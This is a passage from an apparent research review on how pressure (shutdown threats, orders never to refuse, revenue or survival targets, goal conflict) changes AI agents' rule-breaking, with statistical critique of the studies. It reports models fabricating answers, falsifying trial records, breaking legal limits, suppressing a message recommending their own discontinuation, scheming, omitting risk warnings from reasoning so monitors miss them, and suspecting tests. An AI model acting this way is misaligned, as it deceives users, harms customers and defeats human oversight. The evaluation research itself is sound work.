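Fixed-level tests avoid the carry-over and early dropouts that complicate ramp tests such as the one by Sehwag and colleagues. An agent tested at level 4 has had no earlier chances to break the rule, and every level can include the same scenarios. The failure rate at each level is therefore a point on the failure curve, and several points can show whether the rate rises gradually, jumps sharply or stays at zero.

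An agent's earlier actions can strongly affect what it does next. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models 100 scenarios in which their history already included three harmful steps, and asked them to choose the next step. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step under a neutral prompt. When the prompt included one more sentence asking them to stay consistent with their earlier behaviour, they chose a harmful step in 91% to 98% of scenarios. Separate runs remove this influence, but they also miss any pressure that works only by building up during a run.

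### An order not to refuse

*The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested how 11 models perform under threat. The 291 tasks checked whether a model would decline an unanswerable question, ask about an ambiguous one or find the error in a draft solution. In some conditions, a message threatened the model with shutdown or replacement. In others, the task ended with an order that ruled out the cautious response, such as to answer every question and never refuse. Six combinations of these elements produced 67,221 scored answers.

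The threat and the order together significantly lowered accuracy in eight of the 11 models, by 12 to 30 percentage points. The order caused most of the drop. It lowered accuracy in the same eight models when combined with a harmless message, while the threat without the order changed accuracy by less than 3 points in every model. With both the threat and the order, DeepSeek V4 Pro declined 15.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 100%, and its accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed.

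Adding a threat to the order did not reliably increase the pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 27 points when the order came with a harmless message and only 16 when it came with a threat. A tester who assumed that "order plus threat" was a higher level of pressure than "order alone" would have ranked the two incorrectly for this model.

These failures are violations only in a loose sense. The person giving the order wants an answer, so a model that invents one obeys its latest instruction but breaks a general expectation that it will not make things up. In PropensityBench, by contrast, the agent's instructions forbid the dangerous tool throughout.

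### Five levels of the same order

A follow-up study, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, turned the order into a five-level scale. It tested eight models with questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of an invented country, and measured how often they refused to make up an answer. The last column shows how much each step multiplied the odds of a failure.

| Level | Instruction | Correct refusals | Failure rate | Change in odds |
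|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No pressure to answer | 87.6% | 12.4% | – |
| 2 | Try to answer even if uncertain | 90.7% | 9.3% | × 0.7 |
| 3 | Answer directly and do not say "I don't know" | 64.7% | 35.3% | × 5.3 |
| 4 | Always answer and never refuse | 53.7% | 46.3% | × 1.6 |
| 5 | Comply or face shutdown | 51.5% | 48.5% | × 1.1 |

Failures rise sharply between levels 2 and 3. But level 3 is also the first to forbid the correct response, so the levels differ in the kind of pressure as well as the amount. The result shows that this instruction matters, but not that steadily increasing one kind of pressure would lead to a sudden jump in failures. After level 3, each level makes the demand stronger, and failures rise much more slowly.

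*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses levels that differ even more. It gave seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a choice between honest work and a shortcut. The five conditions were no pressure, a time limit, an impossible task, repeated failure and criticism, and a threat of shutdown. These conditions differ in kind and have no natural order, so a slope across them would be meaningless.

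Results in the follow-up study varied widely between models, which the average does not show. Between levels 1 and 4, correct refusals fell from 98% to 31% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 98% to 36% for Mistral Large, but only from 100% to 96% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 100%. Qwen 2.5 72B had the largest fall, from 100% to 14%, but this result is the least certain because the model had only 70 runs across eight conditions.

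Three of those conditions added something to level 4. Three ordinary factual questions before the invented one made almost no difference (54.3% correct refusals instead of 53.7%). Three real geography questions before an invented place raised the figure to 72.2%. In a second experiment on medicine, law and technology, real medical questions lowered correct refusals from 70.5% to 42.2%. If these results are right, a model's history can make it more careful, less careful or neither, so a tester could not correct a ramp test for this effect with a single adjustment.

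The second experiment is much weaker evidence than the first. It had 360 of the study's 5,470 runs, and its two scoring methods, a pattern-matching program and a language model judge, barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.08, compared with 0.40 in the first experiment). Five of the eight models also had the same rate of correct refusals at level 4, 57.1%, which is what 8 out of 14 would give. The only other rate below 100% matches 11 out of 14. If five models each had a 57% chance of refusing on each of 14 independent questions, all five would tie about once in a thousand experiments. More likely, the models failed on the same questions, or the judge's scores depended more on the questions than on the answers.

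Both experiments measured invented facts, which are very different from harmful actions with tools. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted the experiments, and the same model was among those tested. The agent had little room to favour its own model, because the tasks and scoring rules were fixed in advance and a simple program scored the first experiment. Still, someone else should reproduce the perfect score before anyone relies on it.

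Each level also had only one wording, and wording can have a large effect. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in three workplace dilemmas, each with five levels of stakes and five paraphrases per level, and ran every combination 100 times. At a single level, changing only the paraphrase shifted one model's rate of choosing an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. A sharp drop between two levels with one wording each could therefore come from the wording. The drop here has some independent support, because Kumar used a different prohibition for each type of task and still found large drops.

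### How sharp thresholds average into a smooth curve

Suppose ten agents each have a perfectly sharp threshold, so that they never fail below it and always fail from that level upwards. One agent first fails at level 2, two at level 3, four at level 4, two at level 5 and one at level 6. Their average failure rates are:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

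A logistic curve with a threshold of 3.5 and a slope of 1.5 passes within 3 percentage points of all six values, but it describes each agent badly. Three of the ten agents always fail at level 3 and the other seven never do, so no agent has a 30% chance of failing there. An operator uses one agent at a time and needs to know which type it is.

The same thing happens when testers pool different situations for one agent. *Semantic Gravity Wells* pools many prompts and has the smoothest failure curve of the studies discussed here. Its fitted failure rate climbs from 5% to 45% as the model's own probability of producing the forbidden word rises from 0 to 1, but each prompt could have a sharp threshold. The curve also has no usable 50% threshold, because it reaches 50% at a pressure of 1.07, and pressure here is a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

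Averaging gradual curves cannot create a cliff in the same way. If the average of eight models drops by 26 points in one step, as in the follow-up study, the individual drops at that step must add up to about 208 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not drop and GPT-4o dropped very little, so the other six fell by roughly 35 points on average. All six could have dropped moderately, or two could have gone from never failing to always failing while the other four stayed the same. The study's table for individual models covers only levels 1 and 4, so it does not show which happened.

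### Commercial pressure and the size of the harm

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested eight models as sales assistants. The system prompt set one of five levels of commercial pressure, from P0, which was neutral, to P4, which made revenue the only goal and told the model to leave out any warning that might make a customer hesitate. Each of 32 scenarios was run at every level, and in each one the most profitable products could do the customer the most harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (the model protected the customer) to 10 (the model fully carried out harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden call a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

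They also rated how serious the possible harm was in each scenario and correlated these ratings with the models' scores. A negative correlation would mean that a model behaved more carefully when the possible harm was more serious.

| Model | Catastrophic failures at P4 | Correlation with severity of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 0.19 |
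| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 0.29 |

Five models became significantly less careful, and none became significantly more careful. The other three correlations could easily be due to chance. In one conversation, Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions.

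These correlations compare different scenarios, so they may reflect something other than the stakes. For example, healthcare had the highest failure rates for most models. If the healthcare scenarios were also rated the most severe, a general weakness on medical questions would look like indifference to harm. Libert and colleagues avoided this problem by raising the stakes within one smart-home scenario, where an agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it was half the customer's monthly pension. Most of the other models also recommended it less as the price rose, although Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large barely changed. Many models can therefore respond to the size of a harm, at least when nobody has ordered them to ignore it.

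Higher stakes can also make an agent more likely to break a rule. In another of the three dilemmas, an agent detected a chemical leak but needed a manager's approval to intervene. As the potential damage grew, every model became more likely to intervene without approval, except those that already did so almost every time. Across all three dilemmas, behaviour clearly reversed direction as the stakes rose in only five of 27 combinations of model and dilemma, so raising the stakes step by step usually moves behaviour in a consistent direction.

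The results from Petrova and Burden show that failures rise with commercial pressure, but they are weaker evidence about the shape of the rise. P4 introduces a ban on warnings, so it differs from the lower levels in kind, like level 3 in the follow-up study. The wording also varied within levels. One published P2 prompt made maximising revenue the model's sole objective, which is closer to the definition of P3. The average score was 1.08 at P0, and the reported 504% increase at P4 would put the average there at about 6.5. That fits the failure rates in the table only if nearly all the conversations not counted as failures scored just below the cut-off of 7.

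Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the safest model. To check for bias, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 related conversations. Both favoured Claude models by about as much as Claude Opus 4.5 did. The judge's scores also correlated with human scores at 0.84 across 100 conversations, so bias is unlikely to explain the result.

### When permitted actions can no longer reach the goal

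*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) shows a clearer cliff. Eight models managed an investment portfolio for 30 periods, with a legal limit on how much they could put into a risky asset. The return target rose every ten periods. This was a ramp test, since the agent remembered earlier periods, but unlike PropensityBench it included a control run of equal length in which the target stayed the same.

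No model broke the limit in the control runs or in the first ten periods. In the next ten, after the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, seven of the eight models broke it in 90% to 100% of their trades. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose more slowly, to 20% and then 45%. Ling and colleagues point out that the abrupt change follows from their schedule, because the target went from achievable to unachievable in one step. Separate runs with targets just below and just above the achievable return would show whether agents start to break the limit when the target is difficult but still achievable.

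Some agents obey the rules even when the target is impossible to meet legally. In a second task, the models set wages, and in the last ten periods the target was 2,200 yuan while the legal minimum was 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages in 47% to 100% of their decisions. Three never did, including GPT-5.4, which had broken the portfolio limit every time after the target rose. These percentages leave out periods when the agent took no action, so they overstate how often an agent broke the law if it sometimes responded to the impossible target by doing nothing.

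*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* studies the same conflict in 1,000 cases of travel planning, web browsing, tool use and medical advice. The pressure comes from the situation as the permitted options run out. Each of five models worked under low and high pressure. The measure is the share of applicable rules the agent followed at each step, averaged over the run.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Fall in points | Fall as share of starting value |
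|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 10.4 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 13.0 | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 3.4 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 22.4 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 16.6 | 23% |

The paper offers thin evidence for its conclusion that better reasoning speeds up the decline because capable models construct justifications for breaking rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o lost the most points, but they started much higher and still kept more rules than the other three models under high pressure. Relative to its starting score, GPT-4o fell no more than Qwen3-8B, the smallest model. Requiring GPT-4o to criticise its own plan first increased its fall from 16.6 to 18.0 points, but the same step reduced the fall for Qwen3-32B. The capable models wrote more elaborate justifications, according to a GPT-4o judge that agreed well with human raters,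 but more fluent models would be expected to do this whatever caused the violation.

A better test of the cause kept the pressure away from the part of the agent that makes decisions. One call to the model condensed the user's messages and the error logs into a neutral summary, and a second call planned from that summary alone. The fall shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. Urgent wording and repeated errors seem to explain nearly half of the effect for Gemini 2.5 Pro and little of it for GPT-4o. The rest may come from the task itself, which was still impossible.

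### Survival pressure in MemeEconomy

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models played investors who earn points by posting internet memes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they mocked a disability or presented an invented claim about a public figure as fact. The instructions warned that moderators might remove unethical memes. In the high-pressure condition, the agent also had to reach 50,000 points or leave the simulation, and the prompt described past losses and blamed the agent for them.

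All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 10.4 to 19.3). The increases ranged from 6.9 points for Mistral Small to 26.3 for Qwen3-235B. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the figures for individual models. GPT-5.1's rates of 39.13% and 60.87%, for instance, correspond to 9 and 14 out of 23, although the paper reports using 98 events.

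Baseline failure rates ranged from 26% to 79%, so for many of these agents, pressure raised a failure rate that was already high. Within a run, agents chose harmful memes about as often in early rounds as in late ones, which suggests that the framing mattered more than the accumulated losses.

Sakib and colleagues then added the parts of the high-pressure prompt one at a time for three models. The higher target alone raised the rate of harmful choices by 9.3 points over the baseline. Adding the elimination rule, which ties the agent's survival to a number, brought the increase to 29.3 points. More pressure did not always lead to more harmful choices, as the increase fell to 14.4 points when past losses were added, then rose to 17.6 with blame. In a more careful comparison that kept the events and starting conditions the same, the elimination rule added 9.2 points even in calm language, while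 a higher target, threats or aggressive wording each made a difference of 3 points or less. The size of the effect differed between the two experiments, but the elimination rule had the largest effect in both.

Pressure also changed what the agents wrote. Without pressure, GPT-5.1 mentioned a harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme, but under pressure it did so 43% of the time. A monitor that searched the agent's reasoning for such warnings would have missed more of the harmful choices under pressure, when those choices were also more common.

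### What two levels can and cannot show

A comparison of low and high pressure can show that pressure has an effect, in which direction, and whether the effect appears in every model tested, but not how the failure rate changes between those two levels. If an agent fails 10% of the time under low pressure and 60% under high pressure, its failure rate halfway between them could be 10%, 35% or 60%. An operator whose agent works under moderate pressure needs a measurement at that level.

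Two pressure levels also cannot determine the slope. In the short logistic formula, the rates at two levels determine only the slope multiplied by the distance between the levels, and nobody knows how far apart "normal" and "survival" are in MemeEconomy. The same two rates could come from a shallow curve with levels far apart or a steep curve with levels close together.

Differences in percentage points can also mislead, because a curve flattens near 0% and 100%. In MemeEconomy, pressure raised GPT-5.1's rate of harmful choices by 21.7 points and Gemma 3 12B's by only 10.8, from 78.8% to 89.6%. But the odds of a harmful choice rose by a factor of about 2.4 for GPT-5.1 and 2.3 for Gemma, so the effect of pressure on the logistic scale was nearly the same for both models. Gemma's rate rose by fewer points because it started closer to 100%.

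*EAIR* (2026) compared mild and strong pressure to meet performance targets in ten models, with three runs at each level. Several agents were already at the maximum violation rate under mild pressure, so stronger pressure could not raise it. Pressure may still have affected these agents at some level below mild, and a run without any pressure would have shown whether it had.

### Reading a model that never fails

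Claude Opus 4.5 had no catastrophic failures at any level of commercial pressure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never invented a fact in the main five-level experiment. If either model has a threshold for these failures, it is above the highest pressure tested.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) varied the payoff for making a query across 67 combinations and looked for the point at which each model's query rate fell to 50% or below. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 stayed above 50% in every combination, so the paper rightly gives no threshold for them instead of extrapolating from a fitted curve.

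A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate at the pressure level tested, but not at stronger pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 90 questions at level 4 without a failure. If the questions are independent, its true failure rate there is below about 3.3% with 95% confidence. Each level of commercial pressure had 32 scenarios, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 9% for a level with no failures.

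A failure rate that stays at zero as pressure rises may also result from the choice of task or scoring rule. Kumar classed Claude Sonnet 4.6 as immune because its overall accuracy barely moved, but its accuracy fell by 20 points on the ambiguous questions, which made up 11% of the total. A score of 6 from Petrova and Burden's judge would have indicated worrying behaviour without counting as a catastrophic failure. The model may instead have recognised that it was being tested. Before calling an agent immune, testers should try a different kind of pressure and a stricter definition of failure. They should also confirm that the agent will take the forbidden action when the rule is absent, because an agent that never takes it under any instructions may be unable to.

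## Experiments that measure the weight of each circumstance

An agent at work rarely faces one pressure at a time. A tight deadline may come with a threat of replacement, a manager who never checks the results and an instruction to act independently. Comparing low with high pressure cannot show which of these circumstances contributed to a violation. Researchers can find out by adding or removing each one independently and estimating how much it changes the chance that the agent breaks a rule.

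### Switching circumstances on and off at random

Statisticians call this a factorial design. Each circumstance is a factor, and its versions are the factor's levels. A full factorial design tests every combination of levels, so three factors with three levels each require 27 conditions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that such a design can estimate both main effects and interactions. A factor's main effect is its average influence. An interaction is the amount by which the joint effect of several factors differs from the sum of their separate effects.

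A study by the UK AI Security Institute used 12 factors with two to eight levels each, or about 7.4 million combinations per scenario. That is too many to test them all, so the researchers drew the level of every factor at random for each run. Because the draws are independent, runs with a threat, for example, have the same mix of other factors on average as runs without one, so a clear difference in their failure rates must come from the threat.

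Random switching also makes better use of the runs. Suppose a tester has 1,000 runs and ten circumstances that are either present or absent. If each circumstance is present half the time, the tester can compare about 500 runs that have it with about 500 that don't. Adding the circumstances one at a time to a common baseline would divide the 1,000 runs into 11 groups, so each comparison with the baseline would involve only two groups of about 91.

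Political scientists use a similar method, the conjoint experiment, to learn how people weigh the features of a choice. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes the usual result as the average effect of one feature over the distribution of all the others. The measured weight of a threat likewise depends on the mix of circumstances in the test. If threats matter only when nobody is watching, their average weight will be low in a test where someone is usually watching.

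### The UK AI Security Institute's study

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 11 environments built from six basic scenarios. Each environment gives the model a chance for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning acting on its own in a way that violates norms or human intentions. For example, a model that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. A spam filter can bury a security alert about an AI, and an email assistant can fail to send a message that its user asked for. Another language model judged each run against a written description of the specific unsanctioned act.

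Six of the twelve factors are "strategic", because they affect what an agent pursuing a goal would gain or lose by breaking a rule.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether its goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether it faces replacement or another threat | Instructions on how to reason |
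| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether a violation would achieve its aim | Date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether its written reasoning is private | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

The study covered 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The most capable group included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. Of the 628,653 runs, 21% ended in a violation. Järviniemi and colleagues pre-registered the work (they published their questions and planned analysis in advance), and they list where they later departed from the plan.

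They fitted this equation to the results:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))))

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the levels of the 12 factors in a run, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the weight of factor i at that level. The intercept b is the log odds of a violation before any weights are added, so the log odds in a given run are b plus 12 weights. This is much as the linear logistic test model calculates an item's difficulty by adding up the contributions of its components. When Järviniemi and colleagues pooled several models and environments, they gave each pair of model and environment its own intercept but used the same weights for all pairs.

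The Bayesian analysis starts from a broad prior for each weight and reports an average estimate and a 95% interval. Järviniemi and colleagues left six of the 23 models out of one comparison because the data on them were so limited that the results mostly reflected the prior.

### Why the study reports odds ratios

A circumstance that adds c to the log odds of a violation multiplies the odds by exp(c), its odds ratio. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because percentage points can mislead, as they did in MemeEconomy. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by 1.2.

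Suppose two circumstances each have an odds ratio of 1.5 and their weights add. Together they multiply the odds of failure by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. This raises a failure rate of 2% (odds of 0.0204) to 4.4% (odds of 0.0459).

| Failure rate with neither | With one | With both | Total rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 19.2 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 95.3% | 5.3 |

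An operator therefore needs the starting failure rate as well as the odds ratio. In 1,000 runs, the same two circumstances would cause about 24 extra violations for the agent that starts at 2% and 192 for the one that starts at 50%.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, says that an odds ratio of 1.5 roughly means a failure rate 1.5 times as high. This is a good approximation when the initial failure rate is 2%, but when it is 50%, the same odds ratio makes the rate only 1.2 times as high.

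### Whether the weights really add

Whether two circumstances interact can depend on the scale used. If an agent's starting failure rate is 2% and two circumstances each have an odds ratio of 5, either one alone raises the rate to 9.3%, an increase of 7.3 points. Adding both increases to the starting rate gives 16.5%, but adding the weights on the log-odds scale gives 33.8%. If the agent fails 33.8% of the time under both, a tester will find a large interaction in percentage points but none in log odds.

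Järviniemi and colleagues did little to test whether the weights add on their own scale. They checked whether one factor, whether a violation could achieve its aim, mattered more when the agent had a goal, when nobody reviewed its actions or when it had certain instructions on how to reason. They found no significant interactions and tested no others, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than main effects and harder to estimate. The factor they chose had little effect on its own, so the result is weak evidence about whether other factors interact.

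When two circumstances are each present in half the runs, the standard error of their interaction is twice that of a main effect, so measuring the interaction with equal precision takes four times as many runs. Uneven sampling raises that number further. In this study, the agent had a stated goal in 89% of runs and a goal conflict in 75%, which leaves fewer than 3% of runs with neither.

The equation's overall fit is also a reason for caution. For a few pairs of model and environment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same combinations 30 times each to estimate how well violations could be predicted from the factors. An equation extended with factors specific to each environment captured about half of what was predictable on average, and the 12-factor equation often captured much less. Interactions between factors could account for some of the rest, as could details that neither equation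 includes, such as which documents the agent received. The weights are therefore useful for comparing average influences, but a failure rate predicted from them for a particular combination could be badly wrong.

### Which circumstances weighed most

Among the strategic factors, goal instructions and goal conflict had the largest effects. Each raised the odds of a violation by a factor of roughly 1.5, depending on the group of models. They increased violations in 92% of the pairs of model and environment where they had a significant effect. The direction of the effect was less consistent for threats to the AI, and less consistent still for human review of its actions.

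Plain instructions weighed about as much as goals. Telling a model not to do things that people would disapprove of reduced violations, and so did telling it to consult people when unsure. To compare the two groups of factors as a whole, Järviniemi and colleagues calculated the strategic factors' share of the equation's predictive power:

Share = (S − N + T) / (2T)

S is the improvement in fit from adding only the strategic factors to a bare intercept, N is the improvement from adding only the non-strategic ones, and T is the improvement from adding both. If S is 60, N is 50 and T is 100, the strategic factors' share is 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, and for most of the 17 models with enough data it was between 30% and 70%. A different choice of 12 factors could have produced a different split, so the main conclusion is only that both groups matter.

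The share showed no clear trend with capability. Goal conflict seemed to be an exception, with a larger effect on more capable models, but much of this result comes from one environment. There, a user asks an email assistant to send a message opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as a violation. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the message when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be sensible caution.

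Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis after excluding this environment and three others in which a violation could have an innocent explanation. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models, while most other results hardly changed. Much of the large effect that goals appeared to have on these models therefore came from behaviour that may not have been misconduct.

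For some models, the evidence also comes from very few situations. All 678 of GPT-5's violations came from a single environment out of 11, in which the model had to flag an incorrect automated decision while writing a summary.

The measured weight of a circumstance also depends on how prominently the scenario presents it. Whether a violation would achieve its aim had little effect on what the models did, and Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the models' behaviour. But the scenarios spelled out the goal conflict in several paragraphs of messages, while a meeting in the user's calendar could be the only sign that a violation would be pointless. A more prominent sign might have had a larger effect.

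Some circumstances that increased violations also made models more likely to suspect a test. Claude Opus 4.5 said or suspected that it was being tested in about 30% of the runs the researchers checked. In the Claude 4.5 models, a goal conflict increased the odds of such remarks, at most doubling them. The data did not show whether suspicion itself changed the rate of violations, so the measured weight of a goal conflict may include some effect of suspicion.

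### Scenarios tuned until they fail

The study's controls respond to a criticism from within the same institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers reported impressive signs by the apes but rarely estimated how often such signs would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

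Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, and uses elaborate scenarios that encourage the behaviour in question. For example, a model may waver when it is told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. As a control, they suggest giving it equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered as often over desserts, its wavering over shutdown would be poor evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

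How much this criticism matters depends on the claim. One well-documented violation disproves the claim that a model always follows its rules, but a claim about how often or why it breaks them needs a comparison.

Even a comparison can mislead if researchers have tuned the scenario beforehand. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, or "double dipping", as using the same data first to choose what to test and then to test it. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat, runs each 20 times and keeps the one with the most violations. If threats have no effect and every version has a true violation rate of 5%, the chosen version will still show a rate of at least 15% in about 79% of such searches. When the tester then runs that version without the threat, the expected rate is 5%, so the threat will seem to have at least tripled the violation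 rate.

Rerunning the chosen version with the threat still in place would reveal this mistake, but not a second kind of circularity. If the tester keeps rewriting a scenario until the agent fails, the final wording may reliably produce violations only in that exact setup. Removing the threat would then reduce the failure rate, but changing an irrelevant detail might reduce it just as much.

Järviniemi and colleagues faced this danger because the first versions of their environments typically produced no violations. While revising the environments, they tested each change on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, looking for changes that raised the average failure rate. This made the wording less likely to be tailored to one combination or one model.

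The protection was incomplete because the random draws favoured circumstances that Järviniemi and colleagues expected to increase violations. Goal conflict appeared in 75% of runs, but each of the three instructions against unwanted behaviour appeared in only 5%. They therefore mostly tested their revisions in runs with goal conflict and without such instructions, which could exaggerate the effects of both factors. They acknowledge this bias but do not consider it a major problem. They also accept that environments designed to produce violations may not represent ordinary use.

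Scenario selection is a greater concern in *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a similar study which found that an explicit long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming in five agents. The study kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when its instructions included a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it. Removing the goal could therefore reduce scheming partly because the scenarios were chosen for producing scheming when a goal was present.

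### People and models under the same pressures

These weights don't show whether models respond to pressure as people do. Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, gave the same business dilemmas to models and people. Each dilemma sets a company rule against a business goal, such as keeping a large customer who wants a feature that company policy forbids. The respondent can follow the rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior.

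There are 200 basic dilemmas in hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. Each comes in six versions, one without added pressure and five with a single kind of pressure, which makes 1,200 scenarios:

- **Goal alignment:** breaking the rule would help the company's strategy.
- **Risk aversion:** following the rule could cause serious losses.
- **Emotional or ethical appeal:** loyalty or compassion favours an exception.
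- **Social or authoritative influence:** an executive privately approves the exception.
- **Personal incentive:** the decision-maker would earn a bonus or promotion.

Seven people with work experience judged each scenario. Without added pressure, they complied 71.8% of the time and deviated 10.9% of the time. Under pressure, compliance fell to between 42% and 52%, depending on the kind of pressure, as some people deviated and others escalated. Social or authoritative influence raised deviation to 33.4%, multiplying its odds by about 4.1, and personal incentive raised it to 20.1%, multiplying its odds by about 2.1.

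The seven language models differed widely even without pressure. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss complied in 65% to 71% of cases, much like people. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 deviated in 68% to 76%, and GPT-4.1-mini escalated, passing the decision upwards, in about 80%. Under pressure, GPT-5's escalation rate rose from 31.3% to between 54% and 72%. A test that only lets models comply or deviate would miss this response.

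Unlike people, the models did not deviate more when offered a personal reward. With the offer, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss deviated in 0.6% to 4.0% of cases. GPT-5's low rate is weak evidence that it is especially resistant to rewards, because its rates of compliance and escalation without pressure imply that it already deviated in less than 4% of cases. The results for Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 are more informative, because both usually deviated without pressure and did so less often when offered a reward. A reward that had no influence on them would have left their rates about the same, so the drop suggests that the offer acted as a warning of a conflict of interest. Kawarada and colleagues attribute the drop to training that discourages self-serving behaviour.

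A deviation in GAIN is not always a mistake, because the rules are deliberately imperfect and people barely agreed on what to do (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.11). The respondents' choices were also hypothetical, and GAIN tested each pressure alone and at only one strength. It can therefore compare kinds of pressure but cannot provide a failure curve or test whether weights add.

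### Ordering a result or rewarding it

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) changes a single circumstance in 40 scenarios where an agent works with files and programs towards a performance target. In one, the agent must recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory value of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. The agent can report the shortfall or alter the records. The model Minimax-M2.7 overwrote all 25 records and described the change as a correction of data entry errors.

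Every scenario has two versions with the same files, tools and rules. The "Mandated" version orders the agent to achieve the result, though never to break a rule. The "Incentivized" version only makes the result desirable. The paper's updated edition tests 12 models, whose overall failure rates range from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. These five show how differently models responded to the order:

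| Model | Result rewarded | Result ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Each figure comes from 39 or 40 runs, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.5's gap, for example, is ten violations against seven.

Across all the models, 473 pairs of runs had valid results for both versions. The agent failed in both versions in 109 pairs, only when ordered in 50, and only when rewarded in 30. The overall failure rate was 33.6% with an order and 29.4% without, an odds ratio of 1.2. But because the two versions of a scenario form a matched pair, the pairs with different outcomes give a better estimate of the order's effect within a scenario, an odds ratio of 50/30, or about 1.7. The gap between two agents in the Rasch model can be estimated the same way.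 The overall odds ratio is lower because it averages over scenarios with very different failure rates, which flattens the effect just as it flattens a failure curve. Separate intercepts, like those in the UK study, reduce this problem.

Even the figure of 1.7 combines larger and smaller increases in pressure. In the rewarded version of a supply-chain scenario, passing a budget audit is "great but not mandatory", while in the ordered version the agent must ensure it. In the rewarded version of a hospital scenario, the leadership already "requires" a certain safety score, so the order adds little pressure.

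Ignorance of the rules explains few of the violations. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 models with violations recognised at least 82% of those violations as unethical. Newer models were not reliably safer. Across nine model families, only two changes in failure rate between successive versions were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. Grok's rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT's from 6.3% to 21.2%.

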